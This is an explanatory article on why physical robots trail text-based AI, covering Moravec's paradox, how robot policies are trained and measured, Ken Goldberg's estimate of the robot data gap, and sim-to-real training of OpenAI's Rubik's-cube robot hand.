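# Why robots lag behind digital AI, and what Tesla's Optimus and other humanoid programmes have shown

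## How a robot learns a task, and how its ability is measured

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response, usually under computer control. Factories have used robots since the 1960s, mostly arms that weld, paint or lift the same parts in the same place all day. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports an industry count of five million such machines worldwide in 2025. No company yet sells a robot that reliably does ordinary manual work in a place nobody has prepared for it, such as a stranger's kitchen.

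A robot's physical tasks involve locomotion and manipulation. Locomotion means moving the robot's own body by walking, running or rolling. Manipulation means moving, holding, assembling or changing objects with a gripper or hand. Most of the unsolved difficulty is in manipulation. Many companies now work on humanoids, robots with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. They reason that homes and workplaces already suit a human shape.

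AI that works on text, code and mathematics has advanced much faster than robotics. As of late 2026, AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), an essay by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains models for robots, notes that language models could by then solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not write down the answers with a pencil.

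One of the better household results of 2026 comes from Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoids. In September it published a trial of its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes around San Francisco Bay where it had collected no data. The robots had to put away toys, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 237 of 420 attempts (56%), according to the copy of Figure's results in 박정환 (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a post on a Korean developers' forum. They succeeded in 94 of 140 attempts with beds, 87 of 140 with towels and 56 of 140 with toys. Salvador notes that Figure cautions that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics.

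Using a leading general-purpose model to control the robot does not remove the gap either. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) compared ten AI agents, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 76 of 182 manipulation episodes.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described the same mismatch in *The Universal Robot* (1991). By 1965, computers were proving theorems in logic and geometry and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers, but their best programs needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had chess computers among the hundred best players in the world, but a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated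 and unreliable. Moravec concluded that "reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting", an observation researchers now call Moravec's paradox.

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become so efficient at it that people do not notice the skill. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are not very good at it, but this was not obvious until there were computers to compare them with. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about level in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and movement.

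Moravec expected faster computers to remove the deficit, with a first generation of general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010. He estimated that a whole brain performs ten trillion (10¹³) operations per second. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a higher range, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, which is still roughly what a single H100 graphics chip delivers. Computers became fast enough, but the robots Moravec expected did not follow, so processing power cannot have been the whole obstacle.

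Erdil, who wrote the piece for the research group Epoch AI, also finds the evolutionary story incomplete. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that a skill is hard to automate when it is old and when being better at it made a large difference to survival and reproduction. It is easier to automate the more training data a machine can use relative to what a person takes in over a lifetime. In support, he argues that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes while the brain's connections would fill something like 100 terabytes, so evolution cannot have encoded manual skill in the brain directly. It can only have supplied the brain's design and a very good way of learning, and a child then acquires the skill by practice. Current robots have no method that learns as much from as little experience.

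*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from early 2026, raises a different objection, that nobody has ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are too hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find neither group interesting, and the tasks that remain make human difficulty and machine difficulty look like opposites. The essay also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. This is a good argument against treating the paradox as a law that predicts which jobs AI will take next. It does less to weaken the observation that robots struggle with physical tasks people find easy, which still holds after fifty years of attempts to overcome it.

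Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. People explain mathematics and code to each other in writing, but nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. The company trains robot models, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, as does Figure. Figure's September trial did include a direct comparison, though. Figure trained a second set of policies on the same towel, toy and bed data, with the same network design, leaving out only the pretraining on a large collection of recorded human behaviour. Those policies completed 35 of 420 attempts, against 237 with the pretraining. Data clearly matters a great deal, but this does not contradict Erdil, because a machine with a poorer way of learning than a child's needs more examples to reach the same skill.

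### From camera image to motor command

Engineers have two broad ways to control a robot. In the older one, they write a mathematical model of the robot and its task, and program the movements from it. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as efficient in structured, predictable places but poor at adapting, because somebody has to reprogram the robot when conditions change. In the newer one, a neural network learns the movements from examples or practice. The program that turns the robot's sensor readings into its next movements is called its policy, and it is usually a neural network of this kind.

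A robot with a learned policy repeats a short cycle. When a Figure humanoid folds a towel, for example, cameras in its head and palms take pictures, sensors in its fingertips register touch, and sensors in its joints measure the position of each limb. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists these as the inputs to a single network, which outputs a command for every joint from the legs to the individual fingers. The motors carry out the command, the towel moves a little, the cameras take new pictures, and the network computes the next command from those. This can be written as *a* = π(*o*, *g*), where the policy π takes the current observation *o* and the goal *g*, such as the written instruction "fold the towel", and outputs the action *a*. A policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

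The cycle repeats many times a second. According to Gadget Review's *Figure Unveils Helix*, one layer of the first version of Helix controls the movements 200 times a second, and a slower planning layer runs seven to nine times a second. At 200 commands a second, folding a towel in three minutes requires 36,000 commands. Nobody could work them all out in advance, but the cycle makes this unnecessary. If the towel slips by a centimetre, the next picture shows the slip, and later commands can make up for it. The cycle also imposes a deadline that most digital work does not have. A chatbot can spend ten minutes on a hard question without harm, but a robot that stops to compute while a towel slides through its fingers will drop it.

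### Learning to fold a towel

Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* explains that towels are hard for robots to fold because cloth constantly changes shape, has no single correct place to grasp and bunches up if one finger slips. A network therefore has no fixed geometry to memorise.

Training usually begins with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot's movements remotely, for example by moving a second arm that the robot's arm copies. To teach the robot to fold towels, the operator folds one after another while a computer records the camera images, joint sensor readings and operator's commands at each moment. Companies also use teleoperation to get a job done when the policy cannot do it.

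Imitation learning trains a neural network, called a policy, to reproduce an operator's recorded commands. For each recorded moment, the network proposes a command, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the difference between that command and the operator's. A known weakness is that the policy's own small errors can lead it into situations the recordings rarely cover. For example, a good operator seldom tangles a towel badly, so the recordings contain few tangles. If the policy tangles the towel, the network has to act on images unlike those it was trained on.

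Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The robot tries to fold a towel and receives a score, based for example on how closely the corners meet. The training program then makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The method needs no demonstrations, but it does need a great many attempts, most of them bad at the start, and on a real robot someone has to crumple the towel again after each one. Trial and error on hardware can also lead to unsafe movements (Nie, Liu and Wang, *Teach and Grow*, 2026). Developers therefore do much of the training in a simulator and then run the policy on a physical robot, a step known as sim-to-real transfer. Figure trained one layer of Helix 02 entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel copies of the environment.

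Most current systems combine several of these methods. Developers first train a large model on a broad mixture of data and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. Figure's towel policy in the 30 homes was a fine-tuned copy of a model that had learned from recordings of people.

Four differences make all of this slower than training an AI system for digital work. First, text and code already existed in enormous quantities before anyone trained a language model, but robot data, as Nie and colleagues put it, does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. The roboticist Ken Goldberg has estimated the shortfall at 100,000 years of data. Second, a computer can try thousands of versions of a program at once and restore the files after each failure, while a robot folds one towel at a time and cannot undo damage such as a broken plate. Third,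 software can automatically check whether a program passes its tests or a proof holds, but judging a fold takes a person, or cameras and a rule about corners. Fourth, physical work needs a body as well as a computer, and bodies cost money, wear out and differ from one model to the next. Researchers call the body that a policy controls, including its arms, joints, hands and sensors, an embodiment, and a policy that works on one embodiment may fail on another.

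### How errors multiply

The standard measure of a policy is its success rate, the share of attempts at a defined task that end as required. The success rate depends heavily on the task's length. Folding a towel, for example, means finding it, grasping a corner, lifting, finding another corner, spreading the cloth, folding it, smoothing it and carrying it to a basket. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one step does not affect the next, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time and a 100-step task about 37%. To finish the 100-step task 99 times out of 100, a robot needs a 99.99% success rate on every step.

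Measured results can be worse than the formula predicts. *AffordanceWAM* (2026) reports results for a policy on CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm receives five tasks in a row. The policy completed at least one task in 96.1% of runs, two in 92.8%, three in 85.5%, four in 77.8% and all five in 69.5%. If the tasks were independent and each had a 96.1% success rate, the policy would complete all five in 82% of runs. Instead, its success rate on each task, given that it had completed the earlier ones, fell from about 96% on the first task to 89% on the fifth. A likely reason is that each task leaves the arm and the objects in slightly unusual positions for the start of the next.

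Success rates fall more steeply on longer household jobs. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes a program of the same name that supervises robot policies, reports a test of Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 on 50 simulated kitchen tasks, with five attempts at each. π0.5 succeeded in 41.1% of attempts at the 18 tasks that need a single skill, but in 17.6% of attempts across all 50 tasks. These figures imply about 7 successes in 160 attempts, or roughly 4%, at the 32 tasks that combine several skills.

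A robot that can detect a failed step and try it again is more likely to finish a long job. If the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, allowing one retry per step raises a 99% success rate on each step to 99.99%, and the success rate on a 100-step job from 37% to 99%. Real retries help far less. When the supervising program stepped in after a failed attempt, π0.5's overall success rate rose from 17.6% to 26.8%. A policy will often fail again for the same reason, and some failures, like a glass dropped on the floor, allow no second try.

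Because robots complete so few long tasks, some tests also award points for partial progress. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, a policy named DreamZero completed 4.85% of its tabletop tasks but earned a progress score of 34.21. The progress score helps developers see where a policy breaks down, but the completion rate is what matters to someone who needs the task done.

### Five questions about a demonstration

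Predictions of a robot in every home have a poor record. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. A good video makes such forecasts tempting because it can leave out nearly everything that determines whether the robot is ready for use. Five questions cover the missing information.

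1. Who or what controlled the robot?
2. How many attempts did it make?
3. How new to it were the objects and the place?
4. How fast did it work, compared with a person?
5. What happened when it failed?

A smooth performance may come from a policy or from a skilled operator in the next room, and some products mix the two. The important measure is the number of interventions, when a person corrects, resets or takes over from the robot. Under Figure's rules in the 30 homes, an attempt ended and counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Operators also provide a standard to judge a policy against. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested ten policies on 18 real-world tasks. Experts with more than 1,500 hours of teleoperation each did the same tasks through the same kind of robot. Where the expert succeeds and the policy fails, the arm is good enough and the policy is at fault.

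A success rate is more reliable when it is based on more attempts. *HaWMPO* (2026) presents a training method whose policy put a tissue in a box in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 15 of 20 for the policy without it. With samples that small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95% with the method and from 53% to 89% without it, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. A robot that fails one time in ten will still get through 20 attempts without a failure about 12% of the time, so even a perfect score can mislead. Figure's 237 out of 420 puts the true rate between roughly 52% and 61%, or in a slightly wider range because attempts in the same home resemble each other. A single video clip shows one attempt, and the viewer cannot know how many others the company discarded.

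Most policies do worse in unfamiliar conditions. Physical Intelligence calls generalisation, the ability to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects, the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Covering every combination of conditions is hard, because ten kinds of towel, ten table heights and ten kinds of lighting make a thousand situations. One policy in X2Real fell from a 53.9% success rate in conditions like those of its training to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. All twelve policies in *ManipScope* (2026) did worse at each successive level of that test, and at the third level the best of them succeeded 26.4% of the time. In Figure's trial the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, but the three chores were not. Figure had fine-tuned a separate policy for each chore on data from other places, as 박정환 explains, so the trial gives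 little evidence of how the robots would do on a fourth.

Industry measures speed as cycle time, the time a robot or worker takes to complete one repetition of a task. Figure allowed its robots up to three minutes per towel. In one of its videos, a robot took more than five minutes for four towels, according to *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Most people would take about a minute. The delay may not matter in a household if the robot works while everyone is out, but a robot on an assembly line that takes five times as long as a worker holds up everyone after it.

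Failures differ in kind as well as in number. In another of Figure's videos, the robot missed its grasp on the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. This ability to recover matters in long tasks because the chance of an error grows with each step. Switching to a different policy may not help as much as one would hope. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), a test of everyday common sense in manipulation, no policy exceeded 30% on any task, and policies with different designs tended to fail in the same ways. Failures also vary in severity. A towel left in a heap takes the owner a minute to fix, while a humanoid that falls over next to a child could do far more harm, yet a success rate counts each as one failed attempt.

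## The missing data: Ken Goldberg's 100,000-year estimate

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimated the shortage of robot data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, an August 2025 editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of teleoperated robot data he knew of amounted to about one year. If companies kept collecting at that pace, he wrote, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

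Goldberg does not expect general-purpose robots to take that long. He accepts that they will come, and that learning from data will eventually beat hand-engineered methods. But the internet lacks the data robots need, which is video paired with motor commands, and he thinks conventional engineering is the fastest way to start producing it. Ambi Robotics, a package-sorting company he co-founded, works this way, so he has an interest in the approach succeeding.

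### Where the number comes from

Goldberg took the 100,000-year figure from a post on X by Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, dated 12 November 2024. It converts tokens, the small pieces of text or image that a model processes, into the time a person would take to read or view them. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), however, Goldberg said he had calculated the figure himself and that it covered only text.

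Text alone gives a figure of around 100,000 years. Someone who read 250 words a minute for that long without a break would get through about 13 trillion words, or roughly 17 trillion tokens. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, puts the training data of the biggest current models at tens of trillions of tokens. The figure of one year for robots is also plausible. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours of robot data in a year for its first model, equal to 1.1 years of continuous recording, according to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, an essay by the roboticist Chris Paxton.

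The weak point is the comparison between an hour of reading and an hour of robot data. A reader takes in about six tokens a second. A robot's cameras produce hundreds of tokens per picture and many pictures a second, but each picture is nearly identical to the one before, and nobody knows how many of those tokens are useful for training. Paxton assumed one useful token per picture and ten pictures a second, and calculated that a robot would need about 6,300 years to collect the two trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, a language model from Meta. He then raised the figure to 70,000 years, because no robot gathers useful data every second of the day. If a hundred tokens in each picture were useful, the 6,300 years would shrink to 63. Such an estimate shows that robot data is scarce, but because one guess can change it a hundredfold, it can't be used to predict when a useful robot will arrive.

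Goldberg's projection also assumes that robots will need as much data as language models do, which the calculation can't establish. He told the interviewer that they will need much more, because physical skill is harder to learn. Other researchers expect them to need less, since a robot model can start from a model that already understands pictures and language.

### Hours of repetition and hours of variety

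A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which is too much for one robot to record but not for a large fleet. Twenty thousand robots recording 20 hours a day would produce 146 million hours a year and reach the total in six years. Paxton's own plan is faster. He assumed a fleet of 1,000 robots and guessed that simulated data and video of people would each cut the robot time needed by a factor of ten. His 70,000 robot-years would then take about eight months and, he estimates, cost close to a billion dollars. He admits that the arithmetic is made up and that the savings may not multiply.

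Both calculations treat every hour as equally useful. If the world's five million industrial robots all recorded 20 hours a day, they would pass 876 million hours in nine days, but most of them repeat one job, so the recordings would do almost nothing to help a robot fold a towel. Goldberg says this is part of the reason industry saves so little of their data. A thousand hours of one robot folding one towel on one table mostly repeat the first few, while a thousand hours spread over a thousand homes would cover far more of the conditions a policy has to handle. The internet has this variety without anyone having planned it, because millions of people wrote about different things.

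*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a shared research collection, holds about 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text used for large language models. The collection pools more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot, in a project involving 21 institutions (*Open X-Embodiment*, 2023). The survey's ratio is close to Goldberg's 1 to 100,000, though neither measures how varied the data is. The agreement is partly luck, because the survey compares tokens where Goldberg compared hours, and it concerns a different dataset.

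Generalist AI, a company that trains robot models, compared eight pretraining datasets that its partners had collected in different ways. Some came from people doing specified tasks, and others from people doing whatever they liked. The company reports in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than its volume.

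### What each kind of data records, and what it lacks

Apart from simulation, developers' main sources of data are remote-controlled robots, recordings of people, and robots that already do paid work.

Teleoperation gives a policy almost exactly the data it needs, because the computer logs the position of every motor alongside the video, on the same kind of robot that will later do the task. But collecting the data is slow, since eight hours of tedious work produce eight hours of data. Generalist adds that operators move slowly because they cannot feel what the gripper touches, see it poorly and have to cope with delay, so a policy that copies them learns to be slow too. H. Wang of the Chinese robot company Galbot, interviewed in *Development of intelligent robots in the wave of embodied intelligence*, says that Tesla has put thousands of people on this work. Wang expects teleoperation to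 yield millions of examples, where a general model may need billions. Galbot has bet on simulated data instead, so it has an interest in doubting teleoperation, but the arithmetic about working hours is hard to dispute.

Cheaper equipment has made collection easier. In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Paxton credits two research designs. ALOHA is a low-cost set of arms for teleoperation, and a mobile version with four arms sells for a little over $30,000, about the price of a single research arm when Paxton was a student. With UMI, a person records a task without a robot, using a handheld gripper with sensors in any kitchen or workshop. The recording shows how the gripper moved, but the joint movements needed to reproduce that motion still have to be worked out for each robot arm.

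Video of people is the most plentiful source. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people cooking or handling objects. But a flat picture does not show the exact path of each finger in three dimensions, and he says nobody expects to be able to recover it soon. That precision matters because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

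Companies have responded by putting cameras on people. In November 2026 the chip company NVIDIA released 100,000 hours of Human-1M, a million-hour collection that pairs first-person video with continuous tracking of the head and hands (O'Shei 2026, *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*). Developers can use the tracking to convert a hand's path into a gripper's path, without having to guess the hand's path from the video. The recordings still lack joint forces, touch data and the limits of any particular robot's motors.

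The recordings come from ordinary workers. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a seamstress in a Chinese garment factory who earns an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a camera on her head while she sews. The online retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours in two years from as many as 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each. Figure pays members of the public to film their housework through an app, and had received 37.5 million videos from 112 countries by October. Some of the people filmed do not know the purpose. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in southern India for $90 a month, says in NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) that nobody had explained why she had to wear a GoPro.

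EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert's estimate that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to film and another 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At those rates, JD's 10 million hours would cost six to eight billion yuan, or around a billion dollars, which big technology companies can afford.

Robots already at work produce the best data, because it contains real motor commands, objects and mistakes. Goldberg's two examples are Waymo, whose robot taxis carry passengers in several US cities, and Ambi. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, far more than the teleoperated collection behind his estimate. But these machines do only one narrow job. Waymo's data has a similar limit, because it comes from cars that avoid touching things, which is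 little help to a household robot that has to handle nearly everything.

### The embodiment gap

Even a large and varied dataset may be of little use to a particular robot. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, define the embodiment gap as the distance between a model, representation or dataset that robots can share and the executable actions of one particular robot. For example, two robot arms reaching for a cup might receive the same command to move the hand five centimetres forward. If one has a two-fingered gripper and the other a five-fingered hand, they will touch the cup in different places, press on it differently and need different corrections if it slips. Text avoids this problem because a sentence means the same thing on any computer.

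Pooling data from different robots can therefore do harm. *Being-H0.5* (2026), which presents a model from the research group BeingBeyond, reports that when developers simply mix recordings from many bodies, conflicting control signals act as noise and can make the policy worse than training on fewer bodies. The group instead converts all the data to a common format, in which a wrist movement always occupies the same slot whether it came from a person or from one of 30 kinds of robot. It trained the model on 16,000 hours of human video and 14,000 hours of robot data, along with ordinary pictures and text. The model then had some success at tasks it had never seen that particular robot perform. The paper describes this only as a non-zero success rate, so the result is scientifically interesting but far from useful.

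Domae and colleagues also classified 21 methods or groups of methods by the main problem each left unsolved when a shared model is moved to a new robot. For most, that problem was either matching commands to the new robot's controls or handling contact and force. None had safe stopping and recovery as its main unsolved problem, which Domae and colleagues take as a sign that researchers have hardly started on it. People have to do the remaining work by hand on each new robot, and totals of data hours don't include it.

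### How fast the datasets have grown

The one-year estimate was out of date within three months. The table converts the main data collections reported since 2024 into years of continuous recording, the unit Goldberg used.

| Collection | Date | Hours | Years | Contents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, π0 | 2024 | over 10,000 | 1.1 | Robot data | Zhong and colleagues |
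| Ambi Robotics | 2025 | about 193,000 | 22 | Robots sorting packages | Goldberg |
| GEN-0 | November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | People wearing or holding recording devices | Generalist |
| Being-H0.5 | January 2026 | 30,000 | 3.4 | Human video and robot data | *Being-H0.5* |
| GEN-1 | April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 | People wearing or holding recording devices | Generalist |
| Human-1M | November 2026 | 1,000,000 | 114 | First-person video with head and hand tracking | O'Shei |
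| JD.com (planned) | 2028 | 10,000,000 | 1,140 | Video of people in real settings | 易 |
| Goldberg's target | | 876,000,000 | 100,000 | | Goldberg |

Some of this material is now public. Besides NVIDIA's release, the company Lightwheel has published 100,000 hours of first-person video of cleaning, assembly, construction and shop work. Paxton (2026), in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel*, describes this video as cheap to collect and true to real physics.

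Almost all the growth is in recordings of people. Goldberg counted robot data, which has grown much less. Even the human recordings are far short of his target of 876 million hours. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week in late 2025, and at that rate reaching the target would take about 1,700 years. But robots are already improving, and the target only matters if they have to reach it first.

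### What more data has bought

Generalist has published the most detailed evidence. It pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of data, fine-tuned each copy on the same 16 sets of tasks, and measured how far the model's predicted next movement was from the recorded one. The error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here L is the error, D is the number of recorded movements in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants that Generalist fits for each set of tasks. Every tenfold increase in data reduces the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.3, ten times the data would halve the error and a hundred times the data would cut it to a quarter. Language models improve in a similar pattern, and companies have been willing to pay for ever larger training runs because the improvement is predictable. Generalist's models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those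 with six and seven billion continued to improve.

Because a model can predict movements well and still fail at a task, Generalist also tested its models on physical robots. Evaluators did not know which model they were judging. Models with more pretraining succeeded more often after the same 5.6 hours of task data. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, required both the full pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task data.

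Generalist's next model, GEN-1, needed about one hour of robot data per task. It succeeded 99% of the time at each of three jobs, which were servicing a robot vacuum cleaner, folding a box and packing a phone. GEN-0 averaged 64% on the same jobs, and a version with no pretraining averaged 19%. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because little else changed. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret, because Generalist also added reinforcement learning and changed how the model runs. Working without human help, the robots folded more than 200 boxes in a row. They took about 12 seconds per box, compared with 34 for earlier models. Generalist chose the tasks, and it says that others it tried did not reach this level. Long runs of the same job also test reliability, not whether a robot can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen.

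The August 2026 model in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* comes closer to testing novelty. After one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and without further training, it succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of data per task, it reached 83%. The tasks are short, and a job that chained several together would often fail because errors compound, as described earlier. But a robot that can learn a new movement from one example needs a separate dataset for each chore far less.

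Other developers also report gains from human video. According to 易, NVIDIA used more than 400,000 hours of it for its model GR00T 2, and average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%. This score counts partial progress, so the share of tasks completed may well be lower. In Figure's trial in 30 homes, pretraining on recorded human behaviour accounted for most of the successes. Developers still need robot data, however. EconoTimes notes that EgoScale, another project that reported gains from human video, also used matched recordings of people and robots and then trained further on robots. Generalist still needs its hour of robot data. Human recordings seem to greatly reduce the amount of robot data required, which Goldberg's calculation does not account for.

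Paxton points out that robot models can also learn from the same pictures and text as other AI models. Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma, a vision-language model that could already recognise a towel and follow an instruction about one, so the robot data mainly had to teach the movement. This leaves robots with less to learn from their own experience, but the difficult part remains, because web data contains nothing about how hard to grip.

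### Data or engineering

In May 2025, at the robotics conference ICRA in Atlanta, Goldberg moderated a debate on whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published alongside his editorial, presents the arguments, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises them.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for relying on data. Rus said that physics gives clean models of controlled settings, but that the models' assumptions fail elsewhere, and that nobody can write equations for folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the set of demonstrations grew across many tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes, an ability engineers previously had to program.

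Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss university EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling worried about systems "that work, until they suddenly don't", which is serious when a machine can injure someone. Billard argued that robotics, unlike language, has scarce data and endlessly varied tasks, so scaling up without any structure will produce brittle robots. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech wanted both models and data, and gave examples of robots trained only on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a model with some physics in it could anticipate. Tedrake, who favoured data, also thought robotics would probably need both, and said it was unsettled which should lead.

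Paxton, who used to favour hand-designed methods, now agrees with Goldberg that data will eventually solve robotics. They differ over what to do in the meantime, and Goldberg argues for what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. In a conventional system, one module calculates the joint angles that put the gripper at a chosen point, another plans a path that avoids collisions, and a controller corrects the arm as it moves. Engineers can test, repair or replace each module separately, which they cannot do with a single network that turns pictures into motor commands. A company can use a trained network for what it does best, such as recognising an unfamiliar parcel, and leave the rest to modules that engineers understand. The result is reliable enough to sell. Customers' payments then fund the collection of data that improves the robot, and the company moves on to a related task, as Ambi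 did when it went from sorting packages to stacking them.

Wang of Galbot doubts that this can work for general-purpose robots. Carmakers can learn from their customers' driving, but nobody can sell a half-finished robot and expect the buyers to generate its training data. The strength of this objection depends on how serious a mistake is. Goldberg's figures imply that an Ambi machine handles about 520 packages an hour, with a success rate above 99%. When it drops one of the few it mishandles, a worker picks up the parcel and the line carries on. If a household robot dropped a few plates an hour, its owners would get rid of it before it collected much data.

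## Simulation: a hand that solved a Rubik's cube and humanoids that run

A simulator can produce robot data far faster than a fleet of robots can. The program stores the position, speed and mass of every part of a robot and its surroundings, calculates the forces on them, and works out where each part will be a few thousandths of a second later. A policy can control the simulated robot the way it would a real one, without anyone paying an operator or breaking real objects. Goldberg says simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. The record supports both claims. In 2019 OpenAI used simulation alone to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, and the hand managed the hardest scramble in two attempts out of ten. In 2026 a humanoid ran a half marathon faster than any person ever has.

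### The cube-solving hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used a commercial five-fingered hand with 20 motor-driven joints, mounted inside a cage. Three cameras filmed the cube, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. In most experiments the cube also contained sensors that measured how far each face had turned. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, so the project tested sensing and handling, not solving the puzzle.

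The team broke the job into two kinds of move, turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The policy, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, chose a small movement for every joint 12.5 times a second. Its score rose as the cube came closer to the position the next move required, and it gained 5 points for completing a move and lost 20 for dropping the cube.

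Training ran for several months on 64 graphics chips and 920 computers. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice, all of it with a Rubik's cube. That is roughly an eighth of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

### Fitting the simulator to the real hand

Simulated practice is useful only if the simulated hand behaves much like the real one. To check this, the team sent the same commands to both hands while they moved freely and compared the joint positions, which differed visibly. One reason was that the last two joints of each real finger share a tendon, and the segment nearer the palm bends first, as in a human finger. The simulated finger bent both joints by about the same amount.

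The team added the missing tendon and its pulleys to the model, then adjusted the model's settings to make the remaining difference as small as possible. The quantity they minimised was the root mean square error:

E(λ) = √[ (1/T) Σₜ (qₜ − q̂ₜ(λ))² ]

Here qₜ is the joint position measured on the real hand at moment t, q̂ₜ(λ) is the position the simulator gives with settings λ, and T is the number of moments recorded. Engineers call this kind of fitting system identification.

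The cube was harder to model. It has 26 outer pieces that rub against each other, flex slightly and lock when a face is out of line. The simulated cube jammed when its pieces had perfectly sharp edges, so the team shaved 1.4 millimetres off the edges of each piece. They only roughly matched its friction and stiffness to those of a real cube, because they did not believe anyone could model it accurately.

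### Randomising what nobody can measure

They dealt with the remaining errors by domain randomisation, which means training in many slightly different simulators instead of one accurate one. If the simulators cover a wide enough range, the policy should handle the real world as one more variation.

1. Engineers list the properties they cannot measure exactly, such as friction, mass, the delay between a command and the movement, and the colours and lighting in the camera images.
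2. They give each property a range of plausible values.
3. Before each practice attempt, the program draws a value for every property at random and sets up a simulator with those values.
4. The policy attempts the task without access to the values.
5. The training program adjusts the policy to raise its average score over all the simulators.

In symbols, the training program looks for the network parameters θ that maximise

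J(θ) = E_{λ∼P_φ} [ E_{τ∼(π_θ, λ)} [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] ]

The list λ holds one simulator's friction, mass, delay and appearance. The program draws λ from the distribution P_φ, where φ gives the ends of the ranges. The policy π_θ acts in that simulator and produces an attempt τ, with a reward rₜ at each moment t. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. The inner average is over many attempts in one simulator, and the outer average is over all the simulators.

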